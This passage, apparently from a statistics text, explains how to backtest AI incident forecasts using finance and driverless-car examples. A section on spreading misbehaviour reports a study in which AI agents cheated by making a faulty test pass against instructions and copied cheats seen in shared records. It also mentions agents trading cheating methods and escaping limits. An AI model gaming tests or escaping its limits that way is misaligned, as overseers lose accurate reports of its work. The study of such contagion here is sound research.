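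In Pajhede's simulations of a share index with historical-simulation forecasts, looking back ten days roughly doubled the joint test's power with 1,000 days of data. A second version, which estimates a separate probability for each number of days since the last exceedance, did slightly better at the 1% level but could do much worse at 5% because it has many more quantities to estimate. Neither version can detect mild clustering quickly. When the true probability was 1% in normal times and 3% for five or ten days after an exceedance, no test exceeded 50% power with 1,000 days.

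No k is clearly best, because a small one misses slower dependence and a large one groups together weeks with very different risks. A large k also shortens the record, since the analyst can't classify the first k weeks. Pajhede suggests 5, 10 or 20 trading days (a week, two weeks or a month).

Ziggel and colleagues point out that exceedances can cluster for two reasons. One exceedance may make another more likely, or the probability may simply be higher in some parts of the record than in others, with each exceedance independent of the last. Most earlier tests were designed for the first case. To cover both, they add up the squares of the gaps, including the incomplete ones at the start and end:

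S = t(1)² + [t(2) − t(1)]² + … + [t(m) − t(m−1)]² + [n − t(m)]²

The dates of the m exceedances are t(1) to t(m). Squaring gives long gaps extra weight, so S is smallest when exceedances are evenly spaced and grows when they cluster, leaving long gaps between clusters. The analyst simulates the cut-off separately for each number of exceedances. An unusually small S can also indicate that exceedances recur too regularly, such as once every season.

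To test the second case, they changed the exceedance probability from one quarter of the record to the next while keeping the average at 5%. With probabilities of 2%, 6.5%, 3.5% and 8% over 1,000 days, their test detected the changes 46% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. The Markov test detected them 5% of the time, no better than chance, and the Weibull test 2%. When exceedances did depend on recent volatility, their test had the most power in 29 of 54 settings. The Markov test had the most in 12, mostly where volatility faded within days.

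The squared-gap test has this advantage only when the record is long. With a 1% value-at-risk over 252 days, and probabilities that swung between zero and twice the average, it detected the changes only 8% of the time. When exceedances are as rare as the chatbot's, its result also depends on when in the year a cluster occurs. A run in weeks 25 to 27 splits the rest of the year into two moderate gaps and gives an S of 1,252, which about a fifth of random placements equal or exceed. The same run in the last three weeks of the year leaves one long gap and gives an S of 2,502, the highest value possible. The Markov test rejects independence in both cases.

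Bücher, Posch and Schmidtke (2018), in *Using the Extremal Index for Value-At-Risk Backtesting*, apply the extremal index, a general measure of how strongly extreme values cluster. They report considerable power in many of their simulations. Their method uses the size of each return relative to the threshold as well as the zeros and ones of the exceedance indicator, so it recovers some of the information the indicator discards.

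### Choosing the pattern in advance

Campbell explains why no single test is best in every case. Exceedances can be dependent in countless ways, and whoever designs a test has to choose which ones it checks for. If an exceedance today makes another likely in exactly a week, with no effect on the days between, a test of adjacent days can't detect the pattern however long the record is. Spectral tests cover far more patterns, but they spread a small amount of evidence over all of them.

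Analysts can best choose which pattern to test by considering how forecasts usually fail. A bank's forecasts usually fail by reacting slowly to volatility. A chatbot's might fail when a faulty release keeps causing incidents until engineers replace it. If replacing it normally takes three weeks, an analyst could use Pajhede's test with k = 3. As with the variables in a regression test, k has to be fixed before anyone looks at the record.

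The right k also depends on who will use the result. With a four-week review, only dependence at five weeks or more is evidence against the forecast. The chatbot's engineers should still test the shorter lags, because three bad weeks in a row may mean a fault has not been repaired.

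## Serious incidents: few events, often several from one cause

The chatbot has two incidents a week, but the harms that would worry a regulator most are much rarer. Suppose one incident in 26 puts somebody in hospital. That makes four serious incidents a year out of 52 million conversations. Even a good test can establish little from so few events, and less still if several come from the same fault.

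### No events so far: the rule of three

After n conversations without a serious incident, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and advised using it only for n above 30. For the chatbot, nine months without a serious incident, when three were expected, would only just rule out rates above the promised one.

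The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) reported 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta with no crash that killed or seriously injured anyone, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.56 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. By the end of June 2026 the Atlanta total had reached 8.6 million miles, still with no such crash, but it would take about 13.6 million to bring the bound down to the human rate. Across all five of its service areas, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is overwhelming evidence that its serious crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. It still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has not yet driven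 enough miles to test one.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an AI agent act unattended after a human has approved ten of its actions without finding a failure. Ten clean trials leave failure rates up to 26% plausible. The paper also warns that the trials took place under review, whereas the operator needs to know the failure rate without review. About 600 clean trials would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.5%, but at that rate 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

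The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators' guidance uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make them look more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If ten products each have a year without incidents, adding their bounds allows for 30 incidents in the next year, while pooling their records before calculating the bound allows for three.

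Testers also have to fix the amount of exposure in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the driving-safety standard ISO 21448 derives a test distance from the same formula, which for a 5% error means dividing 2.996 by the tolerated rate. If a hazardous event happens before the end, the tester can't simply extend the test to the distance at which one event would have been acceptable, because doing so raises the chance of passing a car exactly at the tolerated rate from 5% to 7.6%.

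### How long it takes to notice a doubling

One serious incident can't settle whether the rate of serious incidents has doubled. Kaur calculates that when harm is rare and one possible rate is twice the other, a single harmful output can at most double the odds in favour of the higher rate.

To detect a doubled incident rate with at most 5% false alarms and at least 80% power, an analyst needs a period in which about ten incidents would be expected at the normal rate. With a Poisson mean of 10, the chance of 16 or more incidents is 4.9%, so the analyst can set the cut-off at 16. If the rate has doubled, the mean is 20 and the chance of reaching the cut-off is 84%. At a normal rate of one serious incident a quarter, the analyst has to wait two and a half years, and by then a chatbot with a doubled rate will have caused about ten extra incidents.

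| True rate, as a multiple of the promised rate | Expected incidents needed at the promised rate | Reject at | Time needed at one a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 30 | 40 | 7½ years |
| 2 | about 10 | 16 | 2½ years |
| 3 | about 3 | 7 | 9 months |
| 5 | about 1.1 | 4 | 3 months |
| 10 | about 0.3 | 2 | 4 weeks |

In the bottom row, two serious incidents within four weeks would be enough to reject the promised rate, and a chatbot ten times as dangerous as promised would produce them 80% of the time. A record of serious incidents can therefore reveal a very large increase in danger fairly quickly, but it is almost useless for detecting a 50% increase.

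All these figures assume that incidents happen independently, and serious incidents in software often don't.

### One faulty update, many people harmed

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the American road-safety regulator, links 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to one software behaviour, in which the cars prioritised moving out of other vehicles' way over waiting for the bus. Every affected car ran the same software, so the citations shared a cause, whereas 12 human drivers who passed a school bus would have made separate mistakes. Waymo updated all the affected cars within two weeks.

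A chatbot update can likewise harm ten people in one week. The exceedance indicator then records only one exceedance. The count includes all ten incidents, but a Poisson model treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

*Overdispersion* means that the variance of a count is larger than its mean, as it was for the Norderney storm surges. Batches produce it. Let faults occur as a Poisson process with mean ν per period, and let each cause B incidents, where B can vary. Then

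mean = ν × E[B] and variance = ν × E[B²], so variance / mean = E[B²] / E[B].

If every fault harms exactly four people, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. With an average of one fault every two weeks, the chatbot would still average two incidents a week, but the variance of the weekly count would be 8 instead of 2.

The *effective number of events* is the number of independent events that would give the same relative precision as the actual count. It equals the count's squared mean divided by its variance. For a year's 104 incidents in batches of four, the count has a variance of 416, so the effective number is 104²/416 = 26.

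An analyst who keeps the Poisson cut-offs will then raise far too many false alarms. The table assumes that the true mean equals the announced one and that each batch falls within one week.

| Test | False alarms if incidents are independent | False alarms with batches of four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 serious incidents expected, reject at 16 | 4.9% | 24% |
| 104 incidents expected in a year, reject at 127 | 1.6% | 14% |
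| 2.7 exceedances expected in a year, reject at 7 | 1.9% | 19% |

To detect a doubling as reliably as before, the analyst needs ten expected faults rather than ten expected incidents. If each year has one fault that causes four serious incidents, reaching that number takes ten years.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of a low incident rate when incidents come in batches. No incidents means no faults, so the rule of three bounds the fault rate at 3/n. With an average of four incidents per fault, the bound on the incident rate is 12/n. At the promised rate, nine months without an incident would occur 5% of the time if incidents were independent and 47% of the time if they came in such batches.

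Batches of unequal size increase the variance further. Suppose nine faults in ten harm one person each and the tenth harms 31. The average is still four people per fault, but the variance of the yearly incident count is about 24 times its mean, so the year's 104 incidents provide about as much information as four independent ones.

The usual correction estimates the ratio of variance to mean from the data and divides the z statistic by the square root of that ratio. This is feasible with two incidents a week, because 52 independent weekly counts would rarely give a ratio above 1.4. With four serious incidents a year, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether a batch happened to occur that year.

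### Counting causes

The alternative is to count faults. If faults occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution however many people each one harms, and the ordinary tests are valid again. But a fault that harms forty people then counts the same as one that harms a single person.

Somebody also has to decide which incidents share a cause, and the developer, who has the logs, benefits from merging them. In the school-bus case, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the Austin school district told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to resolve the problem. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining others from 12 and 14 January 2026. The later incidents could be due to the original fault, an incomplete repair or something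 new. A count of one, two or three causes is defensible, and the investigators would need to settle the count before anyone could run a test.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether incidents share a cause. In July 2026 several people reported that a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files or databases. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026), found no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. One complaint went viral, which could have prompted other users to report deletions, and OpenAI's chief executive described rapid growth in use that same week. Publicity and growth in use would both cluster the reports even if each deletion were a separate accident.

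The benchmark has to use the same unit as the system's incident rate. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet counts its own vehicles that crash, so comparing its rate with the first figure would make an average fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is. Counting injured people per mile would make a fleet look safer than it is as it grew, because more crashes would involve two of its cars and the same injuries would be divided by more miles.

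A developer should report both the number of causes and the number of people harmed, since each can rise without the other. If the number of users doubles while faulty updates stay as frequent, each fault harms twice as many people. The harm rate per conversation and the number of faults are unchanged, but the variance in the number of people harmed doubles relative to the mean, and about twice as many people are harmed in the worst week.

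### When misbehaviour spreads between agents

Incidents can also cause one another. The standard model is the *Hawkes process*, which *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes with examples such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. Background events arrive at random, and each triggers η further events on average, which can trigger more in the same way. If η, the *branching ratio*, is below 1, a background event and its descendants form a family of 1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η) events on average. The batch formula then gives a variance of 1/(1 − η)² times the mean. With η = 0.5, the average family has two events, but the variance is four times the mean, the same as with fixed batches of four. If η is 1 or more, the number of events can grow without limit.

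AI agents that read each other's work can behave this way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the test and offered a way to stop and report the problem. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

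Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied the approach.

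In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, written in the previous round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

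That last contrast is weaker evidence of contagion than it looks, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and seeing honest teammates fail also raised cheating. The experiments that changed only the record are more convincing, and they show that the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the branching ratio for harmful incidents in real use is unknown.

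It is hard to tell contagion from a common cause outside an experiment. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation) examines a case in which agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. They probably wouldn't have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have contributed little. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) adds that agents who never communicate can still fail together because they share a model, a task or an environment. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of escaping its limits and the escapes are independent, the chance that at least one agent escapes is 63%. Without assuming independence, that chance could be anything from 1% to 100%.

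Both explanations produce overdispersion, so engineers can't tell them apart from incident totals. They need to know which one applies because rolling back an update would do little about a cheat that remained in a shared record.

### Pooling products

Combining records from several products is the obvious remedy for scarce data. Four products with one serious incident a quarter each would together reach ten expected incidents in seven and a half months, while one product alone would take two and a half years.

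Pooling works if all four products get worse together. If only one doubles its rate, the total rises by 25%, and detecting a rise that small takes about 110 expected incidents, or nearly seven years. An analyst watching the faulty product alone would notice sooner. If the products do get worse together, it is probably because they share a model. A single bad update can then produce incidents in all four at once, which makes the pooled count overdispersed.

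Pooling different versions has a similar drawback. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and notes that researchers studying older safety systems often group several manufacturers together. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the technology's overall effect, but it doesn't show whether the latest release is worse than the one before.

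Pooling across companies requires exposure figures that most don't publish. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied 736 crashes of self-driving cars from several companies, it could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more often than human drivers do.

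### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose to a user who ignores it. If the chatbot had 20 near misses for every serious incident, an analyst could detect a doubling of the near-miss rate after about six weeks.

The school-bus case is a good argument for counting incidents that injure no one. Austin's schools had recorded at least 19 passings by December 2025, and Good Morning America reported no injuries. A count of injuries alone would have been zero, and 19 passings without an injury would still have left it plausible that up to 15% of such passings injure a child.

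But near misses measure serious harm only if the ratio between the two stays constant, and it often doesn't. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end collisions therefore make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Applying the human ratio of serious to minor crashes to Waymo would overestimate its serious crashes, because it has 82% fewer crashes with any injury but 95% fewer with a serious injury. The most minor events are even less informative. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

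A safety measure can also change the ratio. If a new filter blocks half of the chatbot's dangerous answers and the developer logs each blocked answer as a near miss, near misses will rise while harm falls. Developers who predict rare model behaviour from more common behaviour rely on a similar assumption. Near misses are best used as a reason to investigate and counted separately from serious incidents.

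### Testing several severity levels at once

Instead of adding new kinds of event, the analyst can extract more from each week's count. Like the test that Kratz and colleagues propose, Pearson's Q uses several thresholds. These divide the outcomes into k bins, and Q compares the observed number in each, O(i), with the number that the forecast implies, E(i):

Q = Σ (O(i) − E(i))² / E(i)

If the forecast is right and the sample is large, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose the chatbot has six exceedances in a year, just too few for Kupiec's test to reject the forecast. The milder weeks may add evidence.

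| Incidents in the week | Expected weeks | Observed weeks | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 35.2 | 28 | 1.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 14.1 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 5 or more | 2.7 | 6 | 3.9 |

Q is 6.45, above the cut-off of 5.99, so this test rejects. The observed weeks are about what a mean of 2.5 would produce. (With only 2.7 weeks expected in the last bin, the cut-off is approximate, and a careful analyst would simulate it.)

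Campbell measured the gain by simulating a year of trading results with changing volatility and testing three faulty risk models. The bins covered the worst 1% of outcomes, the next 4%, the next 5% and everything else. In a fourth test, the bank knew its true volatility but underreported it.

| Fault in the forecast | Pearson's Q detects it | Kupiec's test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes constant volatility | 33.3% | 25.5% |
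| Historical simulation | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| Weighted average of recent volatility | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Understates volatility by 5% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Understates volatility by 25% | 94.2% | 79.7% |

The gains are modest except when the forecaster consistently understates the risk, which is the case most relevant to a developer with a reason to look safe. The third model was nearly accurate, and both tests rejected it no more often than they would reject a perfect model.

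Campbell objects that the forecaster has to supply a probability for every bin, which requires more information than a single threshold. Campbell's second objection is that the test broadens the definition of risk, so it may reject a forecast that is sound about bad weeks because it is wrong about ordinary ones. Q also ignores the direction of the error, so a chatbot that was safer than forecast could fail.

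Gordy and McNeil (2019), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, address the second objection by having the tester weight each level by its importance. A *spectral backtest* gives every period a score, the sum of the weights of all the levels that the outcome exceeded, and compares the average score with its expected value. Putting all the weight on one level gives the ordinary exceedance count. American banks must now report, for each trading day, where the result fell in the previous day's forecast distribution, so their regulators can use any weights they like. Gordy and McNeil argue that testers should choose weights that reflect their priorities rather than try to maximize the test's statistical power. For some of the ten bank portfolios they tested, the result depended on the weights.

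For the chatbot, the analyst could award one point for a week with three or more incidents, a second for five or more and a third for seven or more. If the forecast is accurate, the score averages 19.8 points a year. If the mean rises from 2 to 2.4 incidents a week, the expected score rises to 28.0, a shift of 1.9 standard deviations. The same change shifts the number of exceedances by 1.4 standard deviations and the total number of incidents by 2.0, so using three levels recovers most of the information lost with a single threshold. Overdispersion remains a problem, because the expected score and its standard deviation both come from the Poisson model.

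### Measuring the size of the excess

Lopez's scoring method also uses the size of each exceedance. In the version Campbell describes, a period without an exceedance scores 0, and a period with one scores 1 plus the square of the excess over the threshold. With the chatbot's threshold of 4, a week with five incidents scores 2 and a week with fifty scores 2,117.

Such a score registers a mass-harm event, but the analyst still needs a model of incident counts to judge whether the year's average is too high. The result depends heavily on how that model handles incidents that arrive in batches. With a mean of two incidents a week, the expected score is 0.19 a week if incidents are independent and 2.4 if they come in fours. If they do come in fours, an analyst who simulated from a Poisson model would probably reject a forecaster whose mean was correct.

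Campbell concludes that scores of this kind may be better for comparing two forecasts than for judging one. In a comparison, both forecasts are scored on the same batches, and we can see which scored lower without modeling batch size, although a single bad week can still decide the result.

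## Drift in the harm rate

Drift is a lasting change in the chatbot's mean number of incidents per week. A faulty update can cause several bad weeks, but this isn't drift if the mean returns to 2 once engineers repair it. Drift is *sudden* if, say, a new model version raises the mean from 2 to 3 in week 27 and it stays there. It is *gradual* if the mean rises slowly from 2 to 3 over the whole year, perhaps because users keep finding riskier things to ask for.

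The threshold stays at 4 and the announced rate at 5.27% all year, as a fixed benchmark for measuring the effect on exceedances. A forecaster who kept re-estimating the mean would raise the threshold, which would hide most of the change in the exceedance rate. After the sudden rise, the weekly chance of an exceedance jumps from 5.3% to 18.5%, and the average wait for one falls from 19 weeks to just over five. With the gradual rise, the chance is 10.9% at mid-year and reaches 18.5% only at the end of the year.

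### Earlier weeks dilute a late rise

If the mean rises from 2 to 3 at mid-year, the expected number of exceedances is

26 × 5.27% + 26 × 18.5% = 1.4 + 4.8 = 6.2.

The exact test needs seven exceedances to reject. A typical year of this kind therefore passes, even though, for half the year, the chatbot caused 50% more incidents than the forecaster assumed. The 26 ordinary weeks dilute the 26 bad ones, and a later rise would be diluted even more.

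| First week with a mean of 3 | Expected exceedances in 52 weeks | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 87% |
| 14 | 7.9 | 70% |
| 27 | 6.2 | 42% |
| 40 | 4.5 | 15% |

The gradual rise produces 5.8 expected exceedances and a 36% chance of rejection.

Dilution also weakens tests of the incident total. The mid-year rise increases the year's expected total from 104 to 130, and the test that rejects at 127 detects the rise 62% of the time. An analyst who knew to look only at the last 26 weeks would detect it much more often. Rejecting at four or more exceedances in that half-year has a false-alarm rate of 4.5% and detects the rise 73% of the time. Rejecting at 65 or more incidents has about the same false-alarm rate and detects it 94% of the time.

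An exceedance rate averaged over a long period can hide large faults, as it did at five large American banks. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied the banks' daily 1% value-at-risk from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the full period, four of the five banks had exceedance rates that were not significantly different from 1%, but almost all the exceedances fell in the crisis. When they split the record at June 2007, they found that the early thresholds had been roughly twice as high as they needed to be and that every bank had significantly too many exceedances in the crisis. These two faults nearly cancelled in the total. Tests of independence, which use the order of the exceedances, strongly rejected the forecasts of all five banks.

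### Thresholds that learn slowly

Three of those five banks used standard historical simulation, which takes the threshold from the worst recent days. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) shows how slowly this threshold can react. With a 250-day window, the 1% value-at-risk is the loss on the third-worst day. The stock market crash of 19 October 1987 became the new worst day, which moved the old second-worst day into third place. Its loss was almost equal to that of the old third-worst day, so measured risk would have barely changed the day after the crash.

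Pritsker then simulated 200 years of daily exchange rates from a model in which the true risk was known. The estimated value-at-risk was typically off by about 25%. In one stretch of the simulation for the British pound, the true value was 40% to 100% above the estimate for about ten weeks. Yet losses exceeded the threshold on 1.5% of days, which looks tolerable compared with the intended 1%.

Tests for clustering did little better. Errors in the threshold had a correlation of about 0.95 from one day to the next, but the correlation between exceedances on nearby days was only 0.02 or 0.03. Exceedances are rare even when the threshold is much too low, so a long run of bad thresholds produces only a few scattered ones. For a variant that gives recent days more weight, the correlations were about 0.015, and Pritsker calculated that a test using the first six lags would need 37 years of daily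 data to reject independence. That is about 9,300 periods, which would take 179 years to collect from the chatbot's weekly records.

A longer record does not always make a test better at detecting a faulty forecast. In *Pitfalls in backtesting historical simulation VaR models*, Escanciano and Pei (2012) prove that the unconditional test is "always inconsistent" for thresholds set by historical simulation, including a refined version that first adjusts for changing volatility. This means that the test's power against a faulty forecast does not approach 100% as the record grows. In large samples, the power can even fall below the nominal false-alarm rate, so the test rejects a faulty forecast less often than it is supposed to reject a good one.

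The likely reason is that when too many losses exceed such a threshold, those losses enter the window and raise it, which makes further exceedances rarer. The total number of exceedances therefore stays close to its target even when the threshold is too low in dangerous periods and too high in calm ones. Escanciano and Pei found that capital multipliers based on this total were too low as a result, and they proposed a weighted test with better power.

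A forecaster who set each of a chatbot's thresholds from the past year's weekly counts would get similar protection, which is another reason to look for drift against a fixed benchmark.

### Drift can look like clustering

When the benchmark is fixed, drift can make exceedances cluster. Suppose again that the chatbot's mean rises from 2 to 3 at mid-year, and that weeks are otherwise independent, so no exceedance makes another more likely. Over the whole year, an exceedance follows 15.5% of weeks with an exceedance and 11.4% of quiet weeks, just as breaches of the fixed weekly limit clustered in exam season. With enough data, a test would reject independence.

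Such a rejection is ambiguous. *GARCH-UGH* (2021), a paper on estimating extreme market losses, notes that Christoffersen's conditional coverage test strictly speaking detects a departure from either independence or stationarity (a constant exceedance probability). The paper also gives an example of a departure from stationarity. A single fixed threshold fitted to 3,000 days of market data produced roughly the right number of exceedances, but they bunched together because the threshold could not respond to changing volatility.

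A short record makes it harder to tell drift from a cluster. Suppose the chatbot has six exceedances in a year, in weeks 33, 36, 41, 44, 48 and 51. Six is too few for the exact test to reject, and no two are in adjacent weeks, so the Markov test does not reject either. The squared-gap test of Ziggel and colleagues does reject, because fewer than 2% of random placements would reach its sum of 1,158. But the same record could come from drift, such as a new model version that permanently raised the harm rate around week 33, or from a cluster, such as a temporary fault that engineers repaired just after week 51.

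The distinction between a cluster and drift also depends on how long a change must last to count as drift. A four-month fault is a cluster in a ten-year record but looks like a permanent change in a six-month one.

### Three ways to look for a change

The simplest approach is a *rolling window*, in which the analyst counts the exceedances in every stretch of, for example, 26 weeks. A year contains 27 of these windows, and checking them all with the half-year cut-off of four raises the false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 14.8%. Raising the cut-off to five reduces the rate to 4.4%, and the window rule then detects the mid-year rise at least 54% of the time. The full-year count detects it 60% of the time if the analyst rejects at six, with a 5.5% false-alarm rate, so the rolling window is hardly an improvement.

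Windows are more useful when the earlier weeks were unusually safe. If the mean had been 1 in the first half of the year and 3 in the second, the full-year rule would detect the problem only 36% of the time, but the window rule would still detect it at least 54% of the time.

A *change-point test* compares the periods before and after every possible date and picks the date with the largest difference. With incident counts and steady traffic, let N1 and N2 be the totals before and after the date, m1 and m2 the weekly averages in those periods, and m the average over the year. The ratio for that date is

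LR = 2 × [N1 ln(m1/m) + N2 ln(m2/m)].

If the chatbot has 52 incidents in the first half of the year and 78 in the second, the ratio for a mid-year change is 5.2. An analyst who named that date in advance, because a new version launched then, can compare 5.2 with the usual cut-off of 3.84 and reject a constant rate. If the analyst searched for the date instead, 3.84 is too low, because the largest of many ratios is often high by chance. For a long record, with the first and last 15% of possible dates left out, the cut-off for the largest ratio is about 8.7. The typical ratio would pass 8.7 only with about a year of data on each side of the change. Developers can make drift much easier to confirm by keeping a dated list of launches and edits.

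This test estimates the earlier harm rate from the record. The evidence is far stronger if the analyst trusts the promised mean of 2 and knows the date, because the chance of 78 or more incidents in a half-year when 52 were expected is less than one in a thousand.

A version for exceedances uses a running total:

C(t) = exceedances up to week t − (t/n) × exceedances in the whole record.

If exceedances are spread evenly, C stays near zero. In the record with six late exceedances, C falls to −3.7 by week 32, and only about 1% of random placements take it that far from zero. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk forecasts* (Wied, Weiß and Ziggel, 2016) applies this idea to several series of exceedances at once, which would suit a developer with several products. The paper presents its test as one for clustering, although it tests whether the exceedance probability is constant.

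The running total can sometimes distinguish a cluster from a lasting rise. A record with three exceedances in weeks 25 to 27 fails the Markov test but passes the running-total test, because the quiet weeks afterwards balance the quiet weeks before. If the three fall in weeks 50 to 52 instead, the record fails both tests, and it is too early to know whether the bad weeks are over.

The third method adds the week number to the regression test as a *trend term*. Dimitriadis and Puke describe most conditional backtests as closely related tests that use different information, and the week number is one more piece of information, known in advance. In the example, the average date of the six exceedances is week 42 rather than mid-year, and fewer than 1% of random placements are as lopsided.

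A trend term suits gradual drift and uses only one extra coefficient. It loses some power against sudden drift, because a straight line explains 75% of the variation in a mid-year step and 56% of the variation in a step at week 40. The trend can be zero if the harm rate rises in spring and falls back in autumn. An analyst can add the previous week's hit to the regression to check whether exceedances still follow one another after allowing for the trend. However, six exceedances are far too few to estimate both effects well.

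### Data that would separate the explanations

Without new data, the analyst can still split the record at the suspected date and test each part for clustering by shuffling only the weeks within it. The six late exceedances are 3, 5, 3, 4 and 3 weeks apart, which is more even than chance would usually produce. This is evidence against one exceedance setting off the next, and it favours a steady but higher rate since about week 33. The check does not show whether the rate will stay high.

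Later weeks are the best evidence of whether the fault is gone. The chance of 13 weeks without an exceedance is 7% if the weekly mean is still 3, and 50% if it has returned to 2. A quarter with no exceedances would therefore be about seven times as likely if the fault were gone.

Counts from ordinary weeks also help show whether the mean has risen. When it rises from 2 to 3 incidents a week, the share of weeks with at most one incident falls from 41% to 20%. If the exceedances instead come from occasional faulty updates that each harm several people, most other weeks will look as they did before, a difference that only the full counts can show.

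Reading the incident files may resolve the question faster than any test. If one fault caused all six exceedances and engineers have removed it, the analyst has good reason to expect improvement. A developer could also leave a small random share of users on the old model version. If incidents rise equally in both groups, the new version is probably not the cause. With only two or three incidents a week, this comparison would be slow unless it used a more common kind of error.

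### When only the record drifts

All these tests assume that the record measures the same thing throughout. The expected number of *recorded* incidents is really a product:

recorded incidents = harm rate × exposure × share of incidents that reach the record.

If traffic grows by 20% and the share of incidents that get reported rises from 50% to 60%, recorded incidents rise by 44% even though the harm rate stays the same. A chatbot with two recorded incidents a week would then have 2.9, and that increase is almost all of the rise that the earlier examples treated as drift.

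Public counts of AI incidents mix all three factors. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite Stanford AI Index totals of 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. They consider these severe underestimates and take the rise as a sign that safety assurance is falling behind deployment. They may be right, but the totals can't show that AI systems became more harmful per use, because usage also grew. ChatGPT alone grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

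The framework estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and sorts the result into one of four groups. "Escalating" means harm per use is rising while use is stable or growing, and "mitigating" means use is growing while harm per use is not. When use is shrinking, the case is "concentrating" if harm per use is rising and "receding" if it is not. If the data are too poor, the analyst is supposed to leave the case unclassified.

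Its case study asks how often AI systems encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support about it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The case therefore counts as "mitigating", even though 1.6 million more conversations went badly.

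No company published these totals, so the researchers estimated them from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, estimates of the number of American users, and OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. The harmful share comes entirely from those evaluations, so the finding that harm per use fell depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's figures and on the researchers' assumption that other companies' chatbots were similar. When the researchers allowed for an error of up to a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

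The yearly figure also hides a sudden change. By the researchers' estimates, the harmful share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The average for 2025 is 33%, about four times the share at the end of the year. Here dilution makes the improvement look smaller than it was. The researchers acknowledge that comparing whole periods can't reveal a spike that later reverses.

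### How a database can create a trend

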